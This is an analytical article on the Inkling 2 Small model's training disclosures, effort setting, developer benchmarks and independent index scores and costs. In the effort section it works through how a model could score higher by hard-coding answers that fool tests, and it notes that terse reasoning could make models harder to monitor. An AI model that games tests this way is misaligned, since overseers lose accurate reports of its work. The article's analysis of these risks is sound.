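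Thinking Machines Lab wrote a longer document for the first Inkling, on a form for models sold in the European Union. *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. The only dataset it names is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Where the form asks for the most relevant domain names, the company lists only kinds of content, such as academic and code-related material.

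On the form, the company says it did not train on people's conversations with the model. It names no model as a source of synthetic data, although its launch post from the same day names Kimi K2.5. The form adds quantities and a few categories to the shorter page, but little that an outsider could verify.

The company has been more open about the design of Inkling 2 Small. The model card lists 48 layers and 384 experts. Eight experts (2.1 percent) process each token, a smaller share than in the first Inkling or Inkling 2 Mini. Park, who compared the card with the company's published code, reports that the model reads images through a separate vision network of 292 million parameters, whereas the first generation had only a light embedding layer. Park also found a new tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. The company didn't mention this change in the card or the announcement.

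### How the effort setting works

The effort setting lets a user choose how much the model reasons before it answers. In the first generation, it was a number from 0 to 0.99 in the system message, the block of instructions placed before a conversation. According to Unsloth's documentation, when a developer selects "xhigh", the software inserts the line "Thinking effort level: 0.99".

A number in a prompt does nothing unless the model has learned what it means. Thinking Machines Lab taught this during reinforcement learning by changing two things together from one attempt to the next, the effort level in the system message and a cost for each token the model produced. The simplest formula that fits the description is:

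score = R − c(e) × n

Here R is the reward for the task, n is the number of tokens, and c(e) is the penalty per token at effort level e. The penalty is low when effort is high. For example, suppose the model can answer a problem briefly or at length, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
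| Tokens | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of being correct | 60% | 80% |
| Average score at 0.01 per 1,000 tokens | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Average score at 0.05 per 1,000 tokens | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The long answer scores higher when the token penalty is low. At the high penalty, its extra 8,000 tokens incur a deduction of 0.40 but raise the expected reward by only 0.20, so the short answer scores higher. The two score equally at a penalty of 0.025 per 1,000 tokens. Over many such tasks, the model learns to keep reasoning only while further reasoning raises its chance of success by more than the added penalty. The system message specifies which penalty applies. Without that message, the model would face different penalties on identical prompts and could learn only a compromise between them.

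The penalty for using tokens applies only during training. After that, the effort level prompts behavior the model has learned but doesn't set a hard limit, so an effort of 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean half the tokens. A developer who has to cap costs still needs a separate limit on length.

A penalty on tokens also affects reward hacking, because cheating is often quicker than solving the problem. Suppose a hard-coded answer to the problem in the table takes 1,000 tokens and fools the tests 70 percent of the time. With the low penalty, it scores 0.69, just below the honest long answer. With the high penalty, it scores 0.65, well above both honest answers. On these figures, low-effort attempts most need a grader that checks the method.

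During training, the first Inkling's written reasoning grew terser and lost much of its grammar, although no part of the reward specifically encouraged this. Thinking Machines Lab attributes the change to the pressure for efficiency and says the reasoning remained comprehensible. If the trend went much further, people and monitoring programs would find it harder to follow what a model was doing.

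### Effort sweeps and the second generation

An effort sweep runs the same benchmark at several effort settings and plots the score against the compute used. Thinking Machines Lab swept Inkling-Small from "minimal" to "xhigh" on three benchmarks, covering agentic coding, academic questions and instruction following. It measured compute in operations. A 10,000-token answer takes 240 trillion operations on Inkling-Small and 820 trillion on Inkling. On the academic questions, Inkling-Small scored higher than Inkling at every level of compute. The company had earlier reported that Inkling matched Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra on the coding benchmark with a third as many tokens.

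These sweeps are more informative than the single maximum-effort score in most benchmark tables. They are also among the company's easiest claims to check, since anyone who can run the model can repeat them. The known sweeps cover only the first generation. On the same measure, a 10,000-token answer from Inkling 2 Small would take 340 trillion operations, but how its scores rise with effort is unconfirmed.

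Inkling 2 Small keeps an adjustable effort setting, which Thinking Machines Lab calls "variable effort". 智东西 reports that the reward in its reinforcement learning run included a length penalty, meant to balance thinking against efficiency. This is very likely the method used for the first generation, or a close variant. It is unconfirmed whether the model still reads the effort setting as a number up to 0.99 in its system message. The chat template, the file that formats conversations for the model, would show whether it does.

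The smaller Inkling 2 Mini has effort settings with the same names, including "low" and "xhigh". Outside measurements of it suggest that the token penalty doesn't remove all unnecessary reasoning. The company Caveman trained a version of the model to skip repeated checks and dead ends. Caveman's *Introducing Caveling-2-Mini* (2026) reports that this version used 43 percent fewer reasoning tokens at "xhigh" with no loss of accuracy across nine benchmarks. At "low", it used 26 percent fewer and kept about 96 percent of the original accuracy.

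Those are a vendor's tests of its own product, but the results match the formula's prediction. When the penalty per token is close to zero, training does little to remove wasted tokens, while a high penalty has already removed most of them. Inkling 2 Small may also waste tokens at its highest effort setting, but it is a different model and nobody has reported the same experiment on it.

Inkling 2 Small has a new tokenizer, so its token counts are not directly comparable with Inkling-Small's. Park ran the same Korean text through both tokenizers and found that Inkling 2 Small needs about 31 percent more tokens. A Korean answer of the same length would therefore look like greater effort. If the penalty in training counted tokens, it was also larger for Korean reasoning than it would have been with the old tokenizer.

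## The developer's own benchmark results

Thinking Machines Lab chose the tests for the results it published with Inkling 2 Small, the models to compare it with, and most of the settings, such as the effort level and the harness. The most detailed results are for coding, where the model came second on four benchmarks and third on two. The company also tested how well the model speeds up programs for graphics chips, and published results on that test for nine models, including the strongest closed ones.

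### Six coding benchmarks

Thinking Machines Lab compared Inkling 2 Small with four other open-weight models: GLM-5.3-Flash from Z.ai, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from DeepSeek, Muse Spark Open from Meta, and Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI. A dash means Thinking Machines Lab gave no score.

| Benchmark | Inkling 2 Small | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3-Flash | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
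| FrontierCode v2.0 | 25.4% | 28.5% | 17.3% | 14.2% | 7.6% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 72.1% | 77.0% | 68.5% | 63.4% | 60.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro v2 (Hard) | 86.3% | – | 88.2% | – | 82.4% |
| Vibe Code Bench v1.1 | 81.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 30.8% | 76.2% |
| PostTrainBench v1.2 | 31.9% | 30.5% | 31.5% | 36.8% | – |
| Terminal-Bench-Science v0.1 | 5.7% | 12.9% | 8.1% | 4.8% | 1.9% |

In each SWE-Bench Pro task, an agent gets a real code repository and a description of a bug to fix or a feature to add. It succeeds if, after its edits, the tests for that change pass and the older tests still pass. SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE both report the share of tasks resolved. FrontierCode also tests agentic coding but is much harder for these models, the best of which scores only 28.5 percent.

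Vibe Code Bench tests whether a model can build a complete web application from a written description. A program uses the application in a browser and checks that its features work. A model can therefore lose points if, for example, the login form doesn't connect to the database, even when the code in each file is sensible.

PostTrainBench tests whether an AI agent can do a piece of AI research. In its original form, the benchmark gives the agent a few hours on a chip to further train and improve a small language model that has only been pre-trained. The score reflects how well the resulting models do on other benchmarks, so Inkling 2 Small's 31.9 percent is not the share of tasks it solved. The score also measures how well Inkling 2 Small trains other models, not how well customers can fine-tune Inkling 2 Small itself.

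Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark led by Stanford researchers, has 70 tasks from scientists' work in the life, physical, Earth, mathematical and engineering sciences. One task, "neo-orbit-determination", appears in *Inkling 2 Small: An Inkling of Profanity* (Frank, 2026), an article by the evaluation company Vals AI about the model's reasoning during tests. The name suggests that the task is to determine the orbit of a near-Earth object.

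Thinking Machines Lab reports scores for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on five benchmarks, and it has the highest score on four of them. Inkling 2 Small beats it only on PostTrainBench, by 1.4 points. Inkling 2 Small beats Kimi K3 on three benchmarks and loses to it on three. That is a respectable result, because the company trained Inkling 2 Small partly on Kimi K3's traces, and a model that only imitated another would tend to score lower. Inkling 2 Small also beats Muse Spark Open on all five benchmarks they share, and GLM-5.3-Flash on four of five.

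GLM-5.3-Flash's 30.8 percent on Vibe Code Bench looks odd. The model is within nine points of Inkling 2 Small on DeepSWE and ahead of it on PostTrainBench, yet it is 51 points behind at building web applications. It may be weak at this task, or the harness may suit it badly, for instance if its tool calls keep failing because of their format.

The table leaves out closed models, which matters most on Terminal-Bench-Science, where Inkling 2 Small ranks third of five with 5.7 percent. On that benchmark's leaderboard, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 resolves 30 percent of tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 22.4 percent. Every score in the company's row is consistent with three attempts at each of the 70 tasks, or 210 attempts in all. If so, Inkling 2 Small succeeded 12 times and GLM-5.3-Flash 10 times, a difference too small to mean much. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has a more substantial lead, with 27 successes.

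### The margin of error on a 51-task test

Inkling 2 Small's highest score in the table is 86.3 percent, on the hard version of SWE-Bench Pro. It is also among the least precise, because that version has only 51 tasks, according to Thinking Machines Lab's announcement of Inkling 2 Mini. The percentages therefore correspond to 45 tasks for Kimi K3, 44 for Inkling 2 Small and 42 for Muse Spark Open.

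The 51 tasks are a sample of all the similar tasks that the benchmark's designers could have chosen. With a different sample, the score would have come out somewhat higher or lower. For a success rate p on n tasks, the standard error, which is the typical size of that variation, is:

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.863 × 0.137 / 51) ≈ 0.048

The standard error is 4.8 percentage points, or about two and a half tasks. The usual 95 percent margin is 1.96 times that, or 9.4 points either way. This formula is slightly inaccurate for scores near 100 percent. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate, runs from 74 to 93 percent, and both rivals' scores are well inside it. The benchmark would need more than 1,100 tasks to reduce the margin to two points.

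A comparison between two models can be more precise than either score alone, because both models attempt the same tasks and only the tasks on which they differ count. But 51 tasks are too few to show which of these two models is better. At best, Inkling 2 Small solved everything that Muse Spark Open solved, plus two more. If two equally good models differ on two tasks, the same model will solve both half the time. To meet the usual standard of evidence, a model would have to solve everything the other solved plus at least six more tasks, a lead of about 12 points.

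These calculations cover only the uncertainty from which tasks are in the test. An agent may also solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, and averaging over repeated attempts reduces that uncertainty.

### PMPP-Hard, a test of kernel optimization

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, across the thousands of parallel units of a graphics chip. Kernels matter to AI companies because they account for most of the computing time in training and running a model. A simple kernel is often slow because it repeatedly fetches the same numbers from the chip's main memory. When it multiplies two tables that each have 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, it fetches each number 1,024 times. A better kernel copies 32-by-32 blocks of the tables into a small, fast memory and reuses them there, so it fetches each number from main memory only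 32 times.

This work suits an AI agent because the agent can write a version, time it, and try again without asking anyone. PMPP-Hard, probably named after the standard textbook *Programming Massively Parallel Processors*, has 69 such tasks. A kernel has to give correct results, and tests of this kind normally also set a minimum speed.

Thinking Machines Lab gave nine models four independent attempts each, with a budget of ten hours. The nine include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Mistral Large 4.

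| Model | Average tasks solved, out of 69 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 60.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 |
| Kimi K3 | 55.75 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 55.25 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 54.25 |
| GLM-5.3 | 52.5 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 50.25 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42 |

Inkling 2 Small solves 79 percent of the tasks, compared with 91 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 87 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. It solves four more tasks than Mistral Large 4, the other large open-weight model from outside China in the test. Averaging four attempts removes much of the luck within each run, but the choice of tasks still leaves a margin of error of three to seven tasks on each average, depending on how similar a model's attempts are. The differences between Inkling 2 Small and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (one task) and Kimi K3 (one and a half tasks) are too small to rank the three models.

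The company also counted how many tasks each model solved in at least one of its four attempts, a measure called pass@4. GPT-6 Astra solved 63, the same as its average, so it must have solved the same 63 tasks every time. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 64 at least once but averaged 60, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 62 but averaged 55.25. DeepSeek's model can therefore solve almost as many tasks as GPT-6 Astra, but less reliably. A user who can run several attempts and check the results would lose little by choosing it.

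### Tasks solved over time

A model that solves a task in 20 minutes is more useful than one that needs nine hours, but a count at the end of the ten hours treats them alike. The company's second measure takes speed into account. It plots the number of tasks solved so far against elapsed time and calculates the area under that curve, in task-hours. Each solved task contributes the time that remained when the model solved it:

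area = Σᵢ (10 − tᵢ)

Here tᵢ is the time in hours at which the model solved task i, and the sum runs over the solved tasks. A task solved after one hour adds 9 task-hours. The maximum is 690 task-hours, for a model that solves all 69 tasks instantly.

Inkling 2 Small reaches about 494 task-hours and Claude Opus 5.5 about 500, although Opus solves almost six more tasks. Dividing a model's task-hours by the number of tasks it solved gives the average time remaining when it solved them, and subtracting that from ten hours gives the average time at which it solved them.

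| Model | Task-hours | Tasks solved | Average time to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 616 | 63 | 13 minutes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 584 | 60.5 | 21 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 500 | 60 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 497 | 55.25 | 1 hour |
| Inkling 2 Small | 494 | 54.25 | 53 minutes |

On average, Inkling 2 Small solves its tasks in about half the time that Opus 5.5 takes. Part of this difference may be because Opus also solves some tasks that Inkling 2 Small never does, and these are probably hard and slow, which raises Opus's average. But the extra tasks would have to take nine hours each for the two models to be equally fast on the rest. That is an extreme assumption, so Opus was probably slower on many of the tasks that both models solved.

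Elapsed time also depends on how much computation the model needs and on the hardware running it. A model with 17 billion active parameters needs little computation per token, and Thinking Machines Lab can run its model on its own hardware, whereas customers of a closed model share its developer's servers and sometimes wait. Elapsed time therefore gives some indication of how long a customer would wait, but it is a poor guide to how efficiently a model reasons. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro solve more tasks than Inkling 2 Small in less than half the time, so Inkling 2 Small has no special speed advantage among the leading models.

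Thinking Machines Lab reports that Inkling 2 Mini, which has less than a twentieth of the parameters, approaches Inkling 2 Small's score on PMPP-Hard. On DeepSWE, Mini scores much lower, at 48.2 percent compared with Small's 72.1 percent. Kernel work may depend more on persistent trial and error, and less on stored knowledge, than changing a large, unfamiliar codebase does. If so, a good PMPP-Hard score is weak evidence of general programming ability.

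### Vision, reasoning and stated limitations

The company's most vivid evidence of the model's vision is a set of demonstrations. Inkling 2 Small can write a program, look at an image of the result, and revise the code, which lets it correct faults that are hard to find in the code alone, such as a building that floats above its street. In one demonstration, the model built a city simulator that runs in a web browser. The player extends a city from a single road while managing power, budgets and emergencies, and the program generates every building, texture and car without ready-made artwork. In other demonstrations, the model animated origami cranes in the 3D program Blender and turned a map into a video tour of a floor plan.

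In the most demanding example, which involves almost no visual judgment, the model wrote a Python emulator (a program that imitates a computer's hardware) that starts a real copy of the Linux operating system. Linux will not start if the emulator gets common processor instructions wrong, so the model must have handled many small details correctly.

The company chose the demonstrations, so they show that the model can produce such things but not how often it succeeds. A benchmark with a fixed set of tasks would also count the failures. The company's caption for the origami scene mentions a revision to improve the water and a chimney.

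The model card's results for other kinds of work include GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer with a quick web search, and BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. In outside tests of reasoning, Artificial Analysis found that the model scored 29 percent on HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult academic questions, and 56 percent on CritPt v2, a test of research-level physics.

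The company's claim that Inkling 2 Small is "more capable across the board" than the first generation is too broad. The older models accept audio input, and the company lists the lack of it in Inkling 2 Small as a limitation.

### Which results the company put forward

Park found 17 results in the model card that the company had left out of the table in its launch announcement. Two of them are coding results in which Inkling 2 Small scored lower than both GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It scored 82.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified, an older test of the same kind as SWE-Bench Pro, and 13.1 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which gives an agent jobs to complete at a command line.

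The announcement omits SWE-bench Verified, on which GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both beat Inkling 2 Small. It does include a 51-task test on which Inkling 2 Small placed second, but the company gives no score for either of those models on that test. If both had beaten Inkling 2 Small there too, it would have placed fourth. SWE-bench Verified is also more precise because it has 500 tasks, which gives it a margin of error of about 3.4 points, roughly a third of the margin on the 51-task test.

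An innocent explanation is that SWE-bench Verified dates from 2024, and its solutions have been public for so long that many models have probably seen them in training. The company also published the weaker scores in the model card. A developer that wanted only to flatter its model would be unlikely to publish a six-row coding table in which the model leads no row, or to report its overall Intelligence Index score as 30.6 next to 32.6 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

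The source of the rivals' scores is a more serious problem. When a company takes a rival's score from that rival's own report, the two models may have run in different harnesses, with different limits on time and tokens. Thinking Machines Lab states that "evaluation setups vary by model" for the charts that accompany Inkling 2 Mini. Raschka found the same problem in the first Inkling's results, where several rivals' scores came from outside reports while Inkling's own score on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench came from an internal harness. Raschka concluded that small gaps across such setups are hard to interpret. On that version of Terminal-Bench, Inkling scored 63.8 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 82.7, a gap that a change of harness would be unlikely to close. Such a change could much more easily reverse the differences of three to five points between Inkling 2 Small and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash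 on FrontierCode and DeepSWE.

Thinking Machines Lab reports 8.1 percent for Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench-Science, while the benchmark's leaderboard lists 7.1 percent for the model running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. If both figures come from 210 attempts, they differ by two successes, which chance alone could easily produce. The company's figures for Inkling 2 Small agree with outside ones where both exist. Artificial Analysis also reports 25 percent on FrontierCode and 13 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The company may have used the outside figures for those two tests, but either way it did not inflate them.

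Thinking Machines Lab ran all of the first Inkling's tests at the maximum effort setting, 0.99, and let coding runs continue up to 256,000 tokens, according to Raschka. If it tested Inkling 2 Small the same way, the scores are for the model's most expensive setting, and customers who choose a lower one to save money should expect worse results.

The first Inkling scored 54.3 percent on the public version of SWE-Bench Pro, and Inkling 2 Small scored 86.3 percent on the hard part of version 2. The two models attempted different tasks, so the 32-point difference doesn't measure how much Inkling 2 Small improved on the first Inkling.

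## Artificial Analysis's independent tests

Artificial Analysis itself runs every model it ranks, with the same prompts, tools and grading, so its scores are easier to compare than those in the developer's tables. It combines the results into one number, the Intelligence Index. On launch day, Inkling 2 Small scored 31, up 18 points from Inkling-Small and level with Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash at its "high" effort setting. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 when the current series of the index began in late October.

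Artificial Analysis publishes its rankings for free. According to Summify's summary of an interview with the founders, it makes money from businesses that subscribe to its reports and from AI developers that pay for private testing. Some of the developers it ranks may therefore also be customers, which would give it a reason not to offend them, but a reputation for favouring customers would make its reports worth much less. It is unconfirmed whether Thinking Machines Lab pays for any of these services. The lab quoted the score of 31 in its launch announcement, so Artificial Analysis must have tested the model before its public release.

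### How the index works

Version 5.0.1 of the index, in use since November 2026, combines nine tests. Office work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter of the total. Artificial Analysis lists the following weights and numbers of attempts. A test is private if its questions or answers are secret.

| Test | Weight | Tasks | Attempts at each | Private | What the model has to do |
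|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 91 | 1 | Yes | Write memos, spreadsheets and slides for long business projects |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 | 1 | Yes | Carry out office routines across several simulated apps |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 | 5 | No | Answer questions about long professional documents |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 | 3 | Yes | Make a change to a real open-source project |
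| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 | 3 | No | Complete technical jobs at a command line |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 70 | 3 | No | Carry out scientific research tasks at a command line |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 40 | 5 | Yes | Solve research-level physics problems |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | 3,000 | 1 | Yes | Answer factual questions, or decline to |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 | 1 | No | Answer difficult academic questions without tools |

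The index is the weighted sum of the scores. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, based on head-to-head comparisons, instead of a percentage, so Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides the result by 2,000. A gain of 400 Elo points on AA-Briefcase therefore adds three points to the index, the same as a gain of 20 percentage points on FrontierCode.

Models take the two command-line tests in mini-swe-agent, an open-source harness, and take AA-Briefcase and FrontierCode in Artificial Analysis's own harness, Stirrup. Other language models grade the open-ended answers. For AA-Briefcase, the company uses judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, because a judge may favour work by models from its own family.

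Private tests make up 60 percent of the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in October that version 5 was the first in which they formed a majority. Private tests are useful for a model like Inkling 2 Small because nobody outside the company can search its training data for benchmark questions. Its largest gains over Inkling-Small came on private tests, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain those gains. The protection isn't perfect, because the model ran only on the developer's machines before the weights came out, and the private tasks had to pass through those machines.

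### Why scores from different versions don't compare

Inkling 2 Small scores 31 on the current version of the index, 18 points higher than Inkling-Small. Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small* lists the older model at 13, or 10 at an effort setting that uses fewer tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026) reported a score of 40 for Inkling-Small in July 2026, but that score is from version 4.1 of the index and can't be compared directly with Inkling 2 Small's 31.

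Inkling-Small's score fell because Artificial Analysis replaced easier tests with harder ones. Earlier versions of the test suite included GPQA Diamond, on which Inkling-Small scores about 90 percent, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, on which it scores 55 percent. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond in September because the best models had nearly reached its ceiling, and replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Terminal-Bench 4.0 a few days later. At its lower effort setting, Inkling-Small scores 0.5 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (one success in 198 attempts) and zero on Terminal-Bench-Science.

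Other models' scores fell just as far. The small Chinese model Qwen 3.8 27B had 52 points in August, when Willison (2026) called it "truly astonishing" in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. By November, it had 20 points on the new version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis's *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026).

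The gaps between models also differ between versions. The best model that Artificial Analysis counted as open-weight was three points behind the overall leader on version 4.3 and 12 points behind on version 5, so no fixed conversion can turn a 31 on the new index into a score on the old one. Artificial Analysis (2026) also reported in August that an update consisting mostly of new grading models had raised scores slightly.

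Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, sees a general problem behind such revisions. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026), he argues that it is much clearer how developers can raise scores than how anyone can build meaningful tests of the strongest models.

### Where the 31 points come from

The next table shows Inkling 2 Small's scores multiplied by their weights. The scores come from Artificial Analysis, except the Terminal-Bench-Science score, which Thinking Machines Lab published. The two command-line scores for Inkling-Small are from its lower effort setting.

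| Test | Inkling-Small | Inkling 2 Small | Points in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 912 Elo | 1,527 Elo | 7.7 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 5% | 25% | 3.8 |
| AA-Omniscience, avoiding hallucination | 39% | 73% | 3.7 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 32% | 34% | 3.4 |
| HLE-Diamond | 12% | 29% | 2.9 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 46% | 2.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0.5% | 13% | 1.3 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 0% | 5.7% | 0.9 |

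These add up to about 25.9 points. Thinking Machines Lab gives the unrounded total as 30.6, so GDP.pdf and the physics problems must account for the remaining 4.7.

Artificial Analysis also reports that Inkling 2 Small scored 56 percent on CritPt v2, up from 34 percent for Inkling-Small and behind Gemini 3.8 Flash's 65. The 56 percent is almost certainly the score on all 70 problems. The index uses only 40 of them, leaving out 30 that seven leading models solved on every attempt. The 56 percent can't be the figure in the index because, at a weight of 10 percent, it would add 5.6 points and bring the total to 31.5 before GDP.pdf is counted.

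The best GDP.pdf score in October was 33 percent, which is worth 1.65 points. If Inkling 2 Small scored no higher, it solved between 30 and 47 percent of the hard physics problems. That is a good result for its class, but well below the published 56 percent.

AA-Briefcase accounts for about a quarter of both the total and the gain over Inkling-Small. Artificial Analysis's graders also check each piece of work in AA-Briefcase against a list of requirements. Inkling 2 Small met 50 percent of them, up from 20 percent for Inkling-Small.

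Artificial Analysis published the 31 without a margin of error, but the numbers of tasks allow a rough estimate. The formula below combines the standard errors of the separate tests, where w is a test's weight, p the model's score and n the number of tasks:

standard error = √(Σ w² p(1 − p) / n)

This gives a 95 percent margin of about 2.3 points either way if repeated attempts at a task always end the same way, and about 1.2 points if each attempt is independent. The true figure is probably in between. The estimate leaves out AA-Briefcase, whose Elo rating doesn't fit the formula, so the real margin is a little wider. The physics test contributes the most uncertainty because it has only 40 problems.

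The 18-point gain is far too large to be luck. A difference of a point or two between models means much less, although comparing models on the same tasks is somewhat more precise than these margins of error suggest.

### Office routines and coding

AutomationBench-AA shows the largest percentage change, from 5 to 46. It gives a model a job that involves several simulated programs, such as versions of Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. A typical job might be to find overdue invoices, update the customers' records and email the account managers. The score is the share of objectives the model achieves. If the model breaks any of the task's guardrails, for instance by altering a record it should have left alone, it gets zero for that task.

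This scoring favours careful models. A model that achieves nine out of ten objectives but breaks one guardrail scores no better than a model that does nothing. Inkling-Small's 5 percent could therefore reflect broken guardrails, missed objectives or both. The improvement fits the training of Inkling 2 Small, which included tool use and penalties for misconduct, but the total score doesn't show how much of the improvement came from breaking fewer guardrails.

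Inkling 2 Small beats Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 on one of the two coding tests and trails it on the other. At medium effort, Sonnet scores 11 percent on FrontierCode, compared with 25 percent for Inkling 2 Small. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Sonnet scores 30 percent and Inkling 2 Small scores 13 percent.

FrontierCode measures whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's change. The score is based on hidden tests and a checklist, and a model can earn partial credit if it passes every essential check. Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work, including system administration, security and model training, and gives no partial credit. Inkling 2 Small may be better at editing code than at operating a computer.

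The harness may also affect the Terminal-Bench score. mini-swe-agent keeps the full transcript in the model's context and never shortens it. Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling 2 Small with several methods of context compaction, so the model may do worse on long tasks without it. Rerunning Terminal-Bench with compaction on would test this.

Sonnet's effort setting matters even more for this comparison. Inkling 2 Small's lead on FrontierCode is over Sonnet 5.5 at medium effort, where Sonnet reasons much less than it can. At maximum effort, Sonnet scores 42 percent, almost four times its score at medium.

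### The hallucination result

AA-Omniscience contains 3,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. A model may decline to answer. A grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted.

Inkling 2 Small's hallucination rate on this test is 27 percent, down from 61 percent for Inkling-Small. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right:

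hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + declined)

It therefore measures what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. Inkling 2 Small answered 34 percent of the questions correctly. It answered 27 percent of the other 66 percent wrong, which is about 18 percent of all questions. The model attempted 53 percent of the questions, about one percentage point more than the correct and wrong answers combined, so the rest must be partly correct answers. The same calculation gives the remaining figures for Inkling-Small in the table.

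| Out of 100 questions | Inkling-Small | Inkling 2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 32 | 34 |
| Wrong | 41 | 18 |
| Partly correct | 4 | 1 |
| Declined | 23 | 47 |

Subtracting wrong answers from correct ones gives net scores of −9 for Inkling-Small and 16 for Inkling 2 Small, which match the scores Artificial Analysis published. The hallucination rates are slightly lower than the attempt rates alone would suggest because they don't count partly correct answers as wrong. If they did, the rates would be about 66 percent for Inkling-Small and 29 percent for Inkling 2 Small, instead of 61 and 27 percent.

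Inkling 2 Small gives 23 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than Inkling-Small and declines 24 more. Artificial Analysis therefore attributes the lower rate mainly to more selective answering, with only a slight improvement in accuracy. If Inkling-Small had declined 24 of its 77 attempts at random, it would have lost about ten correct answers and ended up with 22. Inkling 2 Small got 34, so it must be better at selecting questions it can answer, or able to answer more of them, and probably both.

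When Inkling 2 Small attempts one of these questions, it is wrong about 34 percent of the time (18 of 53), compared with 54 percent for Inkling-Small. This error rate is different from the 27 percent figure, which is not the chance that a given answer is false. The improvement matters to users who would rather hear "I don't know" than a confident made-up answer. Users who can check the answers may care more about the number of correct ones, which hardly changed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Sonnet 5.5 at medium effort are still ahead, with net scores of 23 and 19.

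The accuracy figures also seem to conflict with Thinking Machines Lab's claim that the second generation is more capable in every area. In July, the original Inkling correctly answered 40 percent of the questions in an earlier edition of AA-Omniscience, and Inkling-Small answered 31 percent. Artificial Analysis has since changed the questions, but Inkling-Small still gets about the same result, so the original Inkling probably gives more correct answers than Inkling 2 Small. The original is also larger, which is consistent with the company's view that factual knowledge depends mostly on total size. Part of the gap may come from questions that Inkling 2 Small declined to answer but could have guessed.

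### What a task costs

Inkling 2 Small produces about 150,000 output tokens per task in the index. Thinking Machines Lab charges $1 per million output tokens, so the output costs $0.15 per task. Artificial Analysis puts the average cost per task at $1.18, which includes input, cached input and output, with each test weighted as it is in the index. Input must therefore account for the other $1.03, or 87 percent of the total.

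Agents read far more than they write. After each step, the harness sends the model the whole transcript again, including every file and error message so far. If an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the final transcript has 200,000 tokens, but the model has read 10.1 million in total, because it reads 2,000 at the first step, 4,000 at the second, and so on up to 200,000 at the last.

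Caching makes this affordable because the service keeps its calculations for text it has already processed and charges less when the same text appears again. For Inkling 2 Small, new input costs $0.30 per million tokens and cached input costs $0.03. In the example, the 200,000 new tokens cost $0.06 and the 9.9 million repeated ones cost $0.30. Without a cache, the same input would cost $3.03. At these prices, $1.03 pays for 3.4 million new tokens or 34 million cached ones, and the average task must use a mixture of the two.

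Inkling 2 Small costs almost six times as much per task as Inkling-Small, even though both models cost $0.30 per million input tokens and the older one is slightly more expensive for output. The newer model produces four times as much output and its input costs more than six times as much, so it probably works through many more steps. Some of the extra cost comes from succeeding at tasks, because a model that stops before finishing costs less to run.

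Artificial Analysis compares Inkling 2 Small's $1.18 with $7.77 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and $10.02 for Sonnet 5.5 at medium effort, two models with similar index scores. Inkling 2 Small looks like much less of a bargain when compared with other models in the company's own data.

| Model and effort | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna (max) | 28 | $0.15 |
| Inkling-Small | 13 | $0.20 |
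| Claude Opus 5.5 (low) | 35 | $0.98 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 31 | $1.18 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | 55 | $1.27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) | 31 | $7.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | Similar to 31 | $10.02 |

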